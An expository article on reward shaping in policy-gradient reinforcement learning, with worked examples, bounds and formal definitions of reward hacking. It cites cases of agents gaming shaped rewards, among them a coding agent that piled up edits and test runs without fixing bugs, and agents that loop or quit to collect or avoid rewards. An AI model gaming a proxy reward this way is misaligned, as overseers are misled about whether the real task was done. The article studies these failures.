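# Reward shaping with intermediate rewards in policy-gradient training

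## Rewards, returns and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. Reward shaping adds further rewards or penalties, usually for intermediate steps, because the reward for the designer's real goal comes late or rarely. For example, if a robot's only reward is one point for reaching its charging station, the designer might add a tenth of a point for each step towards it. The added rewards can shorten training a great deal, but they can also teach the robot to keep collecting them without ever reaching the station. Both outcomes result from how rewards enter the calculation that changes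 the agent, which in a large family of methods is the policy gradient.

### A small navigation task

In an example adapted from a grid world in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step. An episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish, ends when the robot enters either cell 0, a stairwell, or cell 4, which holds the charging station. Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns nothing. These rewards make up the task reward, which expresses what the designer wants done.

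The corridor is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (left and right), a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a rule giving the reward. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The robot's policy, written π(a|s), is the probability of taking action a in state s. Suppose the robot begins with a policy of moving left or right with equal probability in every cell.

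The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the station in two moves has a return of 0.9. One that first steps left and then walks back needs four moves and has a return of 0.729. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. Murphy also interprets discounting as treating the episode as if it had a probability of 1−γ of ending at every step. An agent therefore looks ahead over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, its effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, only the step from cell 3 into the station has any value, so a robot in cell 2 has nothing to guide it. At γ = 1, a long detour has the same return as the direct route.

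Three further quantities describe how good a state or an action is under a given policy. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. For the coin-flip policy with γ = 0.9, the values of cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.170, 0.378 and 0.670. In cell 2, moving right has an action value of 0.603 and moving left 0.153, so their advantages are +0.225 and −0.225. In any state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

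### The policy gradient theorem

One way to improve the robot is to estimate the action values and then pick the best action in each cell. Policy-gradient methods work on the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ (in practice the weights of a neural network), and J(θ) is the expected return from the start. The policy gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which to change the parameters so that J rises fastest. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general formula for it, which in its discounted form reads:

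∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The action value Q sets how far to move in that direction, and E denotes the average over episodes that the current policy generates. As Sutton and colleagues stressed, the formula needs no term for changes in which states the agent visits, even though changing the policy changes them. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own episodes without a model of its environment.

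The gradient gives only a local direction, so following it need not lead to the best policy overall (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Even with one state and two actions, a simple policy-gradient algorithm can settle permanently on the worse action, although its average update is always towards the better one. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) compared this to a random walk that drifts towards one barrier but sometimes ends at the other.

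### REINFORCE, worked by hand

The same paper by Williams introduced REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. It replaces the unknown action value with the return that the agent actually obtained. The agent runs one complete episode under its current policy. It then computes, for every step, the return from that step onward; earlier rewards drop out because an action cannot affect what came before it. Finally it changes the parameters so that the log-probability of each action taken rises in proportion to that return:

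θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where α is the learning rate, a small positive number. (The exact formula keeps the factor γᵗ from the theorem; many implementations drop it, as this example does.)

Each cell in the corridor has one parameter w, and the probability p of moving right is 1/(1+e⁻ʷ). All the parameters start at 0, which gives the coin-flip policy. Williams showed that the gradient of the log-probability for this kind of policy is y − p, where y is 1 for a move right and 0 for a move left. Suppose α = 0.2, γ = 0.9, and the first episode goes left, right, right, right and reaches the station.

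| Step | Cell | Move | Return from this step | y − p | Change to the cell's w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | left | 0.729 | −0.5 | −0.0729 |
| 1 | 1 | right | 0.810 | +0.5 | +0.0810 |
| 2 | 2 | right | 0.900 | +0.5 | +0.0900 |
| 3 | 3 | right | 1.000 | +0.5 | +0.1000 |

After the update, the probability of moving right is 0.520 in cell 1, 0.504 in cell 2 and 0.525 in cell 3. The probability in cell 2 barely changed because the robot moved both left and right there, and the algorithm reinforced both moves. The move left was a mistake, but it was part of an episode that ended well. It takes an average over many episodes to distinguish good moves from those that just happened to occur in successful episodes, which is why REINFORCE estimates are noisy and learning is slow.

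### Baselines

A baseline is a quantity b(s) that the algorithm subtracts from the return before the update, so that Gₜ − b(sₜ) takes the place of Gₜ. It may depend on the state but not on the action. Its average contribution to the gradient is then zero, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1 whatever the parameters are:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

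In cell 2 of the corridor, y − p is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so its average is zero. The average is still zero if both values are multiplied by the same number.

The noise, however, can change greatly. If the station gave a reward of 101 and the stairwell 100, with no discounting, every return would be 100 higher and the expected gradient would be unchanged. But each update would strongly increase the probability of whatever the robot had just done, right or wrong. Subtracting a baseline of 100 from the returns removes the problem. Williams's analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Sutton and colleagues recommended the best available estimate of the value function. With that baseline, the weight on each action is an estimate of its advantage.

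With that choice, the policy also learns from failures. If the robot walks left twice into the stairwell, every return is 0 and plain REINFORCE doesn't change the policy. With the coin-flip policy's values as the baseline, the two moves have weights of −0.378 and −0.170, so the probability of moving right increases in both cells.

Actor-critic methods learn the value function alongside the policy and use it to judge each action after one or a few steps, without waiting for the episode to end. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, also limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of an action. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common in training language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline instead of a learned value function.

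GRPO's baseline is not strictly independent of each answer, because the mean includes that answer's own reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that, for a group of G answers, this only scales the gradient estimate by a constant factor of (G−1)/G, compared with a proper baseline that uses the mean reward of the *other* answers. A small change in the learning rate makes up for the difference.

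### When the reward almost never comes

In the five-cell corridor, a coin-flipping robot reaches the station in half of its episodes. In many tasks, random actions succeed far less often. If the station were 13 steps to the right and any step to the left ended the episode, the robot would need 13 correct flips in a row, which happens on average once in 8,192 episodes. Yet the task would still be small, and its solution would be to step right every time.

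If an agent succeeds in only one of every 10,000 episodes and failures have zero return, plain REINFORCE leaves the policy unchanged after 9,999 of them, because it multiplies each update by the return. Collecting episodes in batches of 100 helps little, because about 99 in 100 batches contain no success. An accurate baseline gives failures some weight, but only about one ten-thousandth as much as a success. This is called the sparse-reward problem. The gradient formula is still correct, and the agent could in principle learn from it, but nearly all of the training time would pass before the first useful episode.

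Language models have the same difficulty when they are rewarded only for the final answer. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if k of R sampled answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1 − k/R and each wrong one −k/R. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. At a success rate of one in 10,000, about one in 1,250 groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. Success rates are not usually this low when training starts, because a pretrained model already solves some of the problems, but they can be for the hardest prompts.

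A late reward also gives little information about which steps earned it. Mishra and colleagues proved that, with a single reward at the end and no discounting, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. Williams described an equivalent problem in 1992, when he attributed REINFORCE's slowness on multi-step tasks to the way it spreads credit evenly over all past steps.

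### Shaping rewards

The usual remedy is to reward the agent for progress. A shaping reward is an extra reward or penalty that the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. The agent trains on the sum of the two, called the shaped reward. In the 13-step corridor, a shaping reward of 0.1 for each step to the right would give half of all episodes a positive return from the first move. For language models, process rewards for individual reasoning steps can serve the same purpose. Other remedies include bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states, but shaping is the most direct way to use what the designer already knows about how to reach the goal.

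The term "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described the reinforcement of successive approximations to a desired behaviour in a 1938 book, but according to Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, he first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943. To train a pigeon to bowl, Skinner worked the feeder switch by hand and rewarded the bird for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it, as Peterson recounts in *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*. The analogy with machine learning is imperfect because an animal trainer raises the standard as the animal improves. A pigeon that has learned to peck the ball no longer gets food for looking at it. In reinforcement learning, a shaping reward often stays in place throughout training, so the agent continues to receive rewards for the early steps.

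If we add a reward of 0.1 for every move to the right in the five-cell corridor, with no discounting and a limit of 100 moves per episode, a robot that walks straight to the station has a task return of 1 and a shaped return of 1.2. A robot that paces between cells 2 and 3 until time runs out makes 50 moves to the right, so its shaped return is 5, but its task return is 0. Pacing is therefore a much better policy under the shaped reward, which is the only reward the policy gradient uses. Researchers have seen agents fail this way in practice since at least 1998, when one was learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Some shaping rewards avoid this problem by design, notably those built from potentials, which are numbers assigned to states.

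An agent's shaped return can rise while its task return falls. Finding out whether a shaping reward has helped therefore requires training one agent with it and another without it, then comparing them on task reward alone.

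## How an added reward changes what the agent optimises

An agent that trains on a shaped reward has a single objective, but that objective is the sum of two. Let J(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and let J_F(π) be the expected return from the shaping reward alone. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected shaped return is

J′(π) = J(π) + J_F(π)

The designer wants a high J, but training raises J′. The more shaping return a policy can collect without doing the task, the higher J′ can be while J stays low.

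### Two gradients in one update

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∇J′ = ∇J + ∇J_F

Every update combines a change that would raise the task return with one that would raise the shaping return. Multiplying the shaping reward by a weight scales its gradient by the same factor. *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks* (2019), which trains agents on a task reward and a reward for novel behaviour, points out that when one gradient is much larger than the other, the updates mostly follow the larger one. Its method avoids tuning the weight by moving the policy in the direction that bisects the angle between the two gradients, whatever their sizes.

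Until the first successful episode of a sparse-reward task, the estimate of ∇J is usually zero, so the shaping gradient determines the whole update and nothing corrects a poorly chosen shaping reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding agent that received points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. The points created a gradient where the task reward gave none, and the agent made more edits and ran more tests without fixing the bugs.

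Once the agent can do the task, the gradients of the task return and the shaping return may pull in opposite directions. Suppose a delivery robot's policy has one parameter, its speed x. The task return is 1 − (x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1, because a slower robot wastes time and a faster one drops parcels. To get the robot moving, the designer adds a shaping return of 0.4x. At x = 1 the task return has a slope of zero, but the shaping return still has a slope of 0.4, so training increases the speed further. The speed settles at x = 1.2, where the slope of the task return is −0.4 and the two slopes cancel. Compared with x = 1, the task return is 0.04 lower and the shaping return is 0.08 higher.

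The same holds for any number of parameters. At a smooth maximum of the shaped return, ∇J′ is zero, so ∇J = −∇J_F. Unless both gradients are zero, a small change to the policy could raise the task return, but it would lower the shaping return by just as much.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that a shaping reward leaves the best policies unchanged in every possible task only if J_F is the same for all policies. To see why, consider a task whose reward is always zero. All policies are equally good at it, so a shaping reward that favoured some of them would change which are best. The converse also holds, because a constant J_F raises or lowers every policy's return equally. A shaping reward that doesn't meet this condition may still be harmless in a particular task.

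### How much task return the agent can lose

Let π* be the best policy for the task and π′ the best policy under the shaped reward. Since π′ is the best under the shaped reward, its shaped return is at least as high as that of π*:

J(π′) + J_F(π′) ≥ J(π*) + J_F(π*)

Rearranging gives a bound on the loss:

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ J_F(π′) − J_F(π*)

Compared with π*, π′ can lose no more task return than it gains in shaping return. This bound requires only that π′ has at least the shaped return of π*, so it also holds for an imperfectly trained policy that reaches that level.

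If the shaping reward is a bonus between 0 and b at every step, the shaping return of any policy lies between 0 and b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1−γ). The task loss is therefore at most b/(1−γ), which is 10 for b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. In the five-cell corridor, where reaching the station earns 1, the robot can lose at most 0.99 at this discount factor, so a bound of 10 gives no protection. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the bonus would have to be at most 0.001 per step.

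The bound is a worst case, and the actual loss is often zero because many choices are all-or-nothing. The robot in the corridor either reaches the station or doesn't, whereas the delivery robot can change its speed gradually. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus for every move to the right, walking straight to the station is the best policy while the bonus is below about 0.0205. Just above that value, pacing between cells 2 and 3 becomes the best policy, and the task return falls from 0.99 to 0. At the threshold, pacing collects exactly 0.99 more shaping return than the direct route, so the loss from pacing equals the bound.

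A common remedy is to lower the weight on the shaping reward until the bad behaviour disappears. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) object in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that this can also remove much of the benefit, and that it does not in general guarantee that the best policy under the original reward remains the best. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained agents on Atari games with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They found that the best weight for the bonus varied between games, and that adjusting the weight during training worked better than any fixed weight.

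### A chain with a loop

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper of the same title by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives a small example in which a shaping reward changes the best policy. Four states, s1 to s4, form a chain that leads to a goal. The agent starts in s1 and can move forward or back. Each move along the chain gives a reward of −1, and the last step, from s4 to the goal, gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move between the four states, which raises it to 2. Moving back still gives −1.

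Moving one step forward and one back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 and returns the agent to where it started, so it can repeat this loop for as long as the episode lasts. Going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Without discounting, an agent that makes 107 loops has already earned more, and the 100 is still available. Each further loop before going to the goal adds 1, so delaying the goal always earns more.

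Klassen's example has no discounting, but adding it shows how the result depends on the horizon. Looping between s1 and s2 forever has a shaped return of

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

and going straight to the goal has a shaped return of

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

The table compares the two policies under the shaped reward and under the original task reward.

| γ | Effective horizon | Shaped return: goal | Shaped return: loop | Task return: goal | Task return: loop |
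|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 78.3 | 5.8 | 70.2 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 103.0 | 50.8 | 94.1 | −100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 105.7 | 500.8 | 96.7 | −1,000 |

At γ = 0.99 the goal is worth about twice as much as the loop. At γ = 0.999 the loop is worth almost five times as much as the goal. The crossover is at about γ = 0.995, an effective horizon of 200 steps. A rough calculation explains this number: the loop earns 1 every two steps, so it takes about 200 steps to match the 100 at the goal. Raising the reward at the goal to 1,000 would only move the crossover to a horizon of about 2,000 steps. (Climbing to s4 and looping there earns 3γ more than looping at the start, which barely moves the crossover.)

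A longer horizon therefore makes this failure worse, although engineers often choose one so that a distant goal keeps its value. The bound from the previous section also grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.999, the agent loses about 1,097 of task return by looping. This is within the bound of about 1,492, the difference in shaping return between the two policies.

This reward is flawed because it gives a bonus for moving forward but no extra penalty for moving back. If each move back also carried an additional penalty of 3, a loop would earn −2, as it did before shaping. The corrected reward is the simplest case of the potential-based rewards that Ng and colleagues proposed. They traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that lacked this form.

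### Repeatable and one-time bonuses

The agent can earn the chain's bonus repeatedly for the same piece of progress. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training agents that work from images, gives an exact condition for avoiding this when the reward depends on a progress score before and after each step. Such a reward adds up to zero over every loop if and only if it is the difference between some function of the new score and the same function of the old one. In the chain, the extra rewards for a step forward and a step back add up to 3, so the condition fails.

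The condition also rules out rewarding the agent with its current progress score at every step, though this may look safer. An agent with a score of 0.9 would then receive a reward of 0.9 for each step in which it does nothing. This gives it an incentive to stay just short of the goal, particularly if reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the rewards.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked a language model to write shaping rewards for small grid worlds. In one of these, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. One generated reward added 0.02 for every forward action. The agent learned to walk in circles, which gave it a high shaped return, but it succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiment, an endless series of forward actions has a discounted return of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching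 the goal in this type of grid world earns at most 1. Agents without shaping succeeded in 2.3% of episodes, so the generated reward was no worse than no shaping, but a hand-written shaping reward led to success in every one of the final episodes.

The agent can receive a one-time bonus, also called a milestone bonus, only once per episode, for example when it first picks up the key, so it cannot accumulate the bonus by looping. With m such bonuses of at most b each, the shaping return and the task loss are each at most m·b, whatever the horizon. For a single bonus of 0.1, the bound is 0.1, compared with 10 if the agent could receive the bonus at every step.

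One-time bonuses can still change the preferred route, as Wang and colleagues also note. Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor receives 0.2 the first time it enters cell 1, which is in the wrong direction. With γ = 0.9, the detour through cell 1 lowers the task return from 0.9 to 0.729, but the bonus brings the shaped return to 0.929, so the detour is now better than the direct route. The robot still reaches the station, but two steps later than it could have. With less discounting, the delay reduces the return by less, so a smaller bonus is enough. At γ = 0.99, any bonus above 0.02 makes the detour the better route.

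To follow the detour, the robot must go left the first time it is in cell 2 and right the second time. It can do this only if it remembers or can observe that it has already received the bonus. A one-time bonus makes the reward depend on the past, so the task is a Markov decision process only if the state includes which bonuses the robot has received.

*ELLA* (2021) deals with both problems. It rewards an agent for completing simple instructions on the way to a more complex one, but limits the bonus for each simple instruction to one per episode, which prevents loops. If the episode succeeds, it subtracts all the bonuses at the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. Two successful episodes therefore compare as they would under the task reward alone, so the detour has no advantage. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, so the agent still learns from partial progress, but the bonuses must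 be small enough that a failure never scores higher than a success.

### A changed optimum or a changed learning path

In the chain and in the corridor, the shaping reward changes which policy is best. Better training makes this failure more certain, because the agent gets better at maximising the shaped reward. Even when the best policy stays the same, the shaping reward can lead the agent into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although much better policies exist.

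Distance rewards often cause this second kind of failure. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied mazes in which the agent scores 1 if it finishes at the goal and otherwise loses points in proportion to its final distance from it. No final position scores higher than the goal, so the optimum is unchanged. But an agent in a maze may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall, and every small step away lowers its score. Trained with PPO on this reward, the agent learned to go down a corridor that ended near the goal, and it did not reach the goal in any of five runs. Two methods that used only the sparse reward each found the goal in one run out of five. So the experiment shows that the distance reward trapped the agent, but not that the agent would have succeeded without it.

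*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method that trains a robot arm from starting positions close to the goal and gradually moves them further away. The method works with a sparse reward alone. When the researchers added a penalty for distance from the goal, performance dropped considerably on a task with a key but hardly changed on a task with a ring. They concluded that, for distant starting positions, distance was a poor measure of progress and pulled the policy towards a local optimum.

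One-time bonuses can also leave an agent stuck. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent received a reward the first time it interacted with a piece of metal it needed for its task. It picked up the metal, then kept dropping it and picking it up again until its 100 steps ran out. In a hunting task, another agent picked up an axe and then did nothing. Neither behaviour earned any further bonus, so the bonus is unlikely to have made either one optimal. Perhaps training made the agents more likely to pick things up in general without teaching them what to do next.

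A designer can tell the two failures apart by comparing the trained agent's shaped return with that of a policy known to do the task well, such as a hand-written one. If the agent's shaped return is higher, the shaped reward favours the wrong behaviour, and the designer has to change it. If it is lower, the agent has not found the best policy under its own reward, and more exploration or a different starting point may help. For example, the robot that paces in the undiscounted corridor has a higher shaped return than one that walks straight to the station, so the problem is the reward. The trapped agent in the maze has a negative shaped return, while reaching the goal would give it 1, so the problem is the learning.

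### A formal definition of reward hacking

Researchers often describe both failures as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, usually the true reward and a proxy, the imperfect substitute on which the agent trains. In shaping, the task reward is the true reward and the shaped reward is the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π₁ and π₂ such that

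J(π₁) < J(π₂) and J′(π₁) > J′(π₂)

Moving from π₂ to π₁ raises the shaped return and lowers the task return. If no two such policies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable, so no policy change that raises the shaped return can lower the task return.

Very few shaping rewards meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, an unhackable pair must rank them all in the same order. The only exception is when one of the rewards makes all policies equally good. This is because a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, so both returns change gradually as action probabilities do. If the two rewards differ at all in which changes count as improvements, the shaped reward will rank some two policies with nearly equal task returns in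 the wrong order.

According to *STARC*, by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), only three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the whole ranking. These are multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, adding a potential-based reward, and changing how the reward for an action depends on the next state while keeping its average for that action the same. Any shaping reward that does not amount to some combination of these is hackable, including the forward bonus in the chain, the 0.02 per forward action and the one-time bonus in cell 1.

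The definition also includes the distance reward in the maze, although the best policy under that reward is correct. Suppose one policy always stops 1 metre from the goal, and another reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends 5 metres away. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and the penalty is 1 point per metre, the first policy has a shaped return of −1 and the second has 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, but only the second ever reaches the goal. The definition therefore covers shaping rewards that mislead the agent during learning as well as those that change the optimum.

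Restricting the set of policies makes the condition easier to meet. If the set contains only deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, a small enough bonus is always safe in a finite environment, because it cannot reverse the order of two policies if b/(1−γ) is less than the difference between their task returns. But policy-gradient methods train policies that choose actions at random, so the stricter result applies to them.

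A pair of reward functions can be hackable without causing any harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a pair counts as hackable if the functions rank any two policies in opposite orders, even policies that training would never reach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that hackability alone does not show whether the trained policy performs well or badly.

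Other definitions depend on the outcome of training. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define reward hacking as convergence to behaviour that maximises the sum of the rewards at the expense of the real one. This covers a changed optimum but not an agent stuck in a local optimum. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition also needs a threshold for how poor the result must be. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. On their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journey times under normal driving, but the correlation broke down when a policy optimised speed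 alone.

In the corridor, the three definitions can agree or disagree, depending on the bonus. With a bonus of 0.1 for each move to the right and γ = 0.99, the robot paces and has a task return of 0, compared with 0.485 for the coin-flip policy. If the coin-flip policy is the base, this is reward hacking under all three definitions. With the one-time bonus of 0.2 in cell 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot takes the detour and has a task return of 0.729, less than the direct route's 0.9 but well above the coin-flip policy's 0.378. The pair of reward functions is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define it, and the result is reward hacking according to Lidayan and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it, because the robot still does better than before training.

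## How penalties change behaviour

A penalty is a negative shaping reward. It lowers the return from the action that incurs it, and the policy gradient then makes that action less probable. The probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, so the alternatives become more probable, whether or not they help with the task. The alternative with the smallest penalty is often to do nothing or to end the episode.

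The simplest penalty is a fixed negative reward at each time step. If every episode has the same length, this penalty lowers all returns equally and does not change which policy is best. If the agent can influence the length, the penalty encourages shorter episodes. This is useful when only success ends an episode, but if an episode can also end without success, the penalty encourages that just as much. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a minimal case in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The agent should end the episode at once if the reward is −1 per step, and never end it if the reward is +1.

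### Learning to quit

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, an attempt at a task takes 40 steps, and success earns a reward of 100. The agent can also end the episode immediately for a return of 0. A novice that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has an expected return of 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 per attempt, so it does better to quit. A skilled agent that always succeeds gets 100 − 40 = +60. Attempting the task is better than quitting only if the success rate is above 40%. The best policy, with or without the step penalty, is to master the task and always attempt it. But a policy gradient improves returns starting from the novice's current ability, so the penalty can teach it to quit before it masters the task.

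Suppose the agent attempts the task with probability q = 1/(1+e⁻ᵘ), where u is a single parameter, as in the corridor. While the success rate is 30%, the expected return is −10q and its gradient with respect to u is −10q(1−q), so the average update lowers q. If q starts at 50% and the learning rate is 0.1, q falls to about 10% after 13 average updates and to 1% after a little over 100.

The agent can improve its skill only in episodes when it attempts the task, so the gradient for skill shrinks in proportion to q. Over those hundred or so updates, the agent makes only as many attempts as it would in about six updates if it always tried. If that is enough practice to raise its success rate above 40%, the gradient for u changes sign and the agent returns to the task. If not, the agent learns to quit before it learns the task. It could still recover in principle, because q never reaches zero,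 but at one attempt per 100 episodes it improves very slowly.

In this example, the penalty makes the optimal policy harder to reach through training but doesn't change which policy is optimal. If no policy could succeed more than 40% of the time, quitting would be the best policy under the shaped reward.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same problem in a simulated pendulum that the agent has to keep upright. The episode ended if the pendulum tipped too far, so when the agent received a penalty at every step, there was a local optimum at which the policy tipped the pendulum over to avoid further penalties. Adding a bonus for every step before termination removed that optimum, as did replacing the penalties with rewards between 0 and 1.

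Another remedy is to penalise quitting. If ending the episode early carried a penalty of 40 in the example above, the novice would compare −10 with −40 and keep trying. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) applies this idea to an agent that decides when to call a computationally intensive simulator. Each call reduces the return by 1, so an agent that never calls the simulator would get the maximum return of 0 without reaching its target. Every unsuccessful episode therefore receives a penalty that brings its return to −L−1, where L is the maximum number of calls allowed. The worst successful episode scores −L, so success always scores higher than failure.

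A survival bonus, which rewards the agent for every step it stays upright, has to be the right size. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with TD3, an actor-critic method, using bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. They then tested all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step.

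The timing of a step penalty also matters. Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions. One of them subtracted 0.02 per step during the last fifth of the allowed time if the agent had not yet reached the goal. They judged that this penalty discouraged exploration. The PPO agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes, but the reward also gave a repeated bonus for holding the key, so the result does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

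### Effort and energy

An agent can avoid an effort penalty by staying still, without ending the episode. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) tested this on the mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Each step carried a penalty equal to the square of the force applied, at most 1, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 100. Until the car first reached the goal, it could learn only that effort was penalised. With advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method, the car reached the goal in only one of ten training runs and stayed at the bottom of the valley in the other nine.

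In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), researchers trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. Low penalties on joint torque and speed led to unnatural movements, while high penalties made the robot stand still. Standing was already a good local optimum because it avoided most of the penalties for moving. The researchers solved the problem by introducing the penalties gradually.

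Moderate effort penalties can work well. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several weights on a penalty for electrical power. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 cut power use by 23%, from 17.7 to 13.7 watts, while the error in the robot's speed rose from 7.9% to 9.2%. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) notes that energy penalties can also produce stable, natural gaits. Its reward function penalises the absolute value of mechanical work. Otherwise, negative work would earn a positive reward, and the policy could collect it by exploiting errors in the simulated contact forces.

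A designer can also penalise inaction more than action. *MAPPER* (2020), a method for guiding robots through a grid, sets a penalty of 0.1 for a move, 0.5 for waiting and 5 for a collision.

### Collisions and errors

A small penalty can be enough to reduce collisions when the agent already performs its task. *The One RING* (2024), which trains a navigation policy for robots of many shapes, reports that a penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of journeys without any collision from 46.9% to 60.6%. The original reward already discouraged collisions indirectly, because they slowed the robot down and each step reduced its reward.

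If a collision also ends the episode, the agent can collide to avoid further penalties. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars that it could not observe. The penalty at each step was 0.05 plus the distance to the target. In preliminary runs in which collisions ended the episode, the policy trained without an extra safety term collided in 100% of episodes. Hao does not identify the cause, but the policy may have learned to hit the pillars because doing so stopped the step penalties.

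In the main experiments, the arm could pass through the pillars but received a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one. Hao then tried two ways to keep the arm away from the pillars. The first raised the collision penalty to 5 or 10. The second kept it at 0.2 and added another penalty that applied within 8 cm of a pillar and grew as the arm got closer. The tests included thicker pillars than those in training.

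| Collision penalty | Proximity penalty | Training runs | Smallest gap to a pillar | Safe success, training size | Safe success, thickest pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | no | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | no | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 | yes | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

A collision penalty is the same for a path 1 mm from the pillar as for one 50 mm away, so the per-step penalty favours the shorter, closer path. Making the collision penalty 25 times larger barely changed the gap, and making it 50 times larger helped in only a few runs. The proximity penalty worked because it changed the reward before contact. But it also made paths about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached its target in 93.5% of test episodes, compared with 99.0% without the safety term. Most of the missed targets were at the far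 edge of the workspace.

### The length of a model's answer

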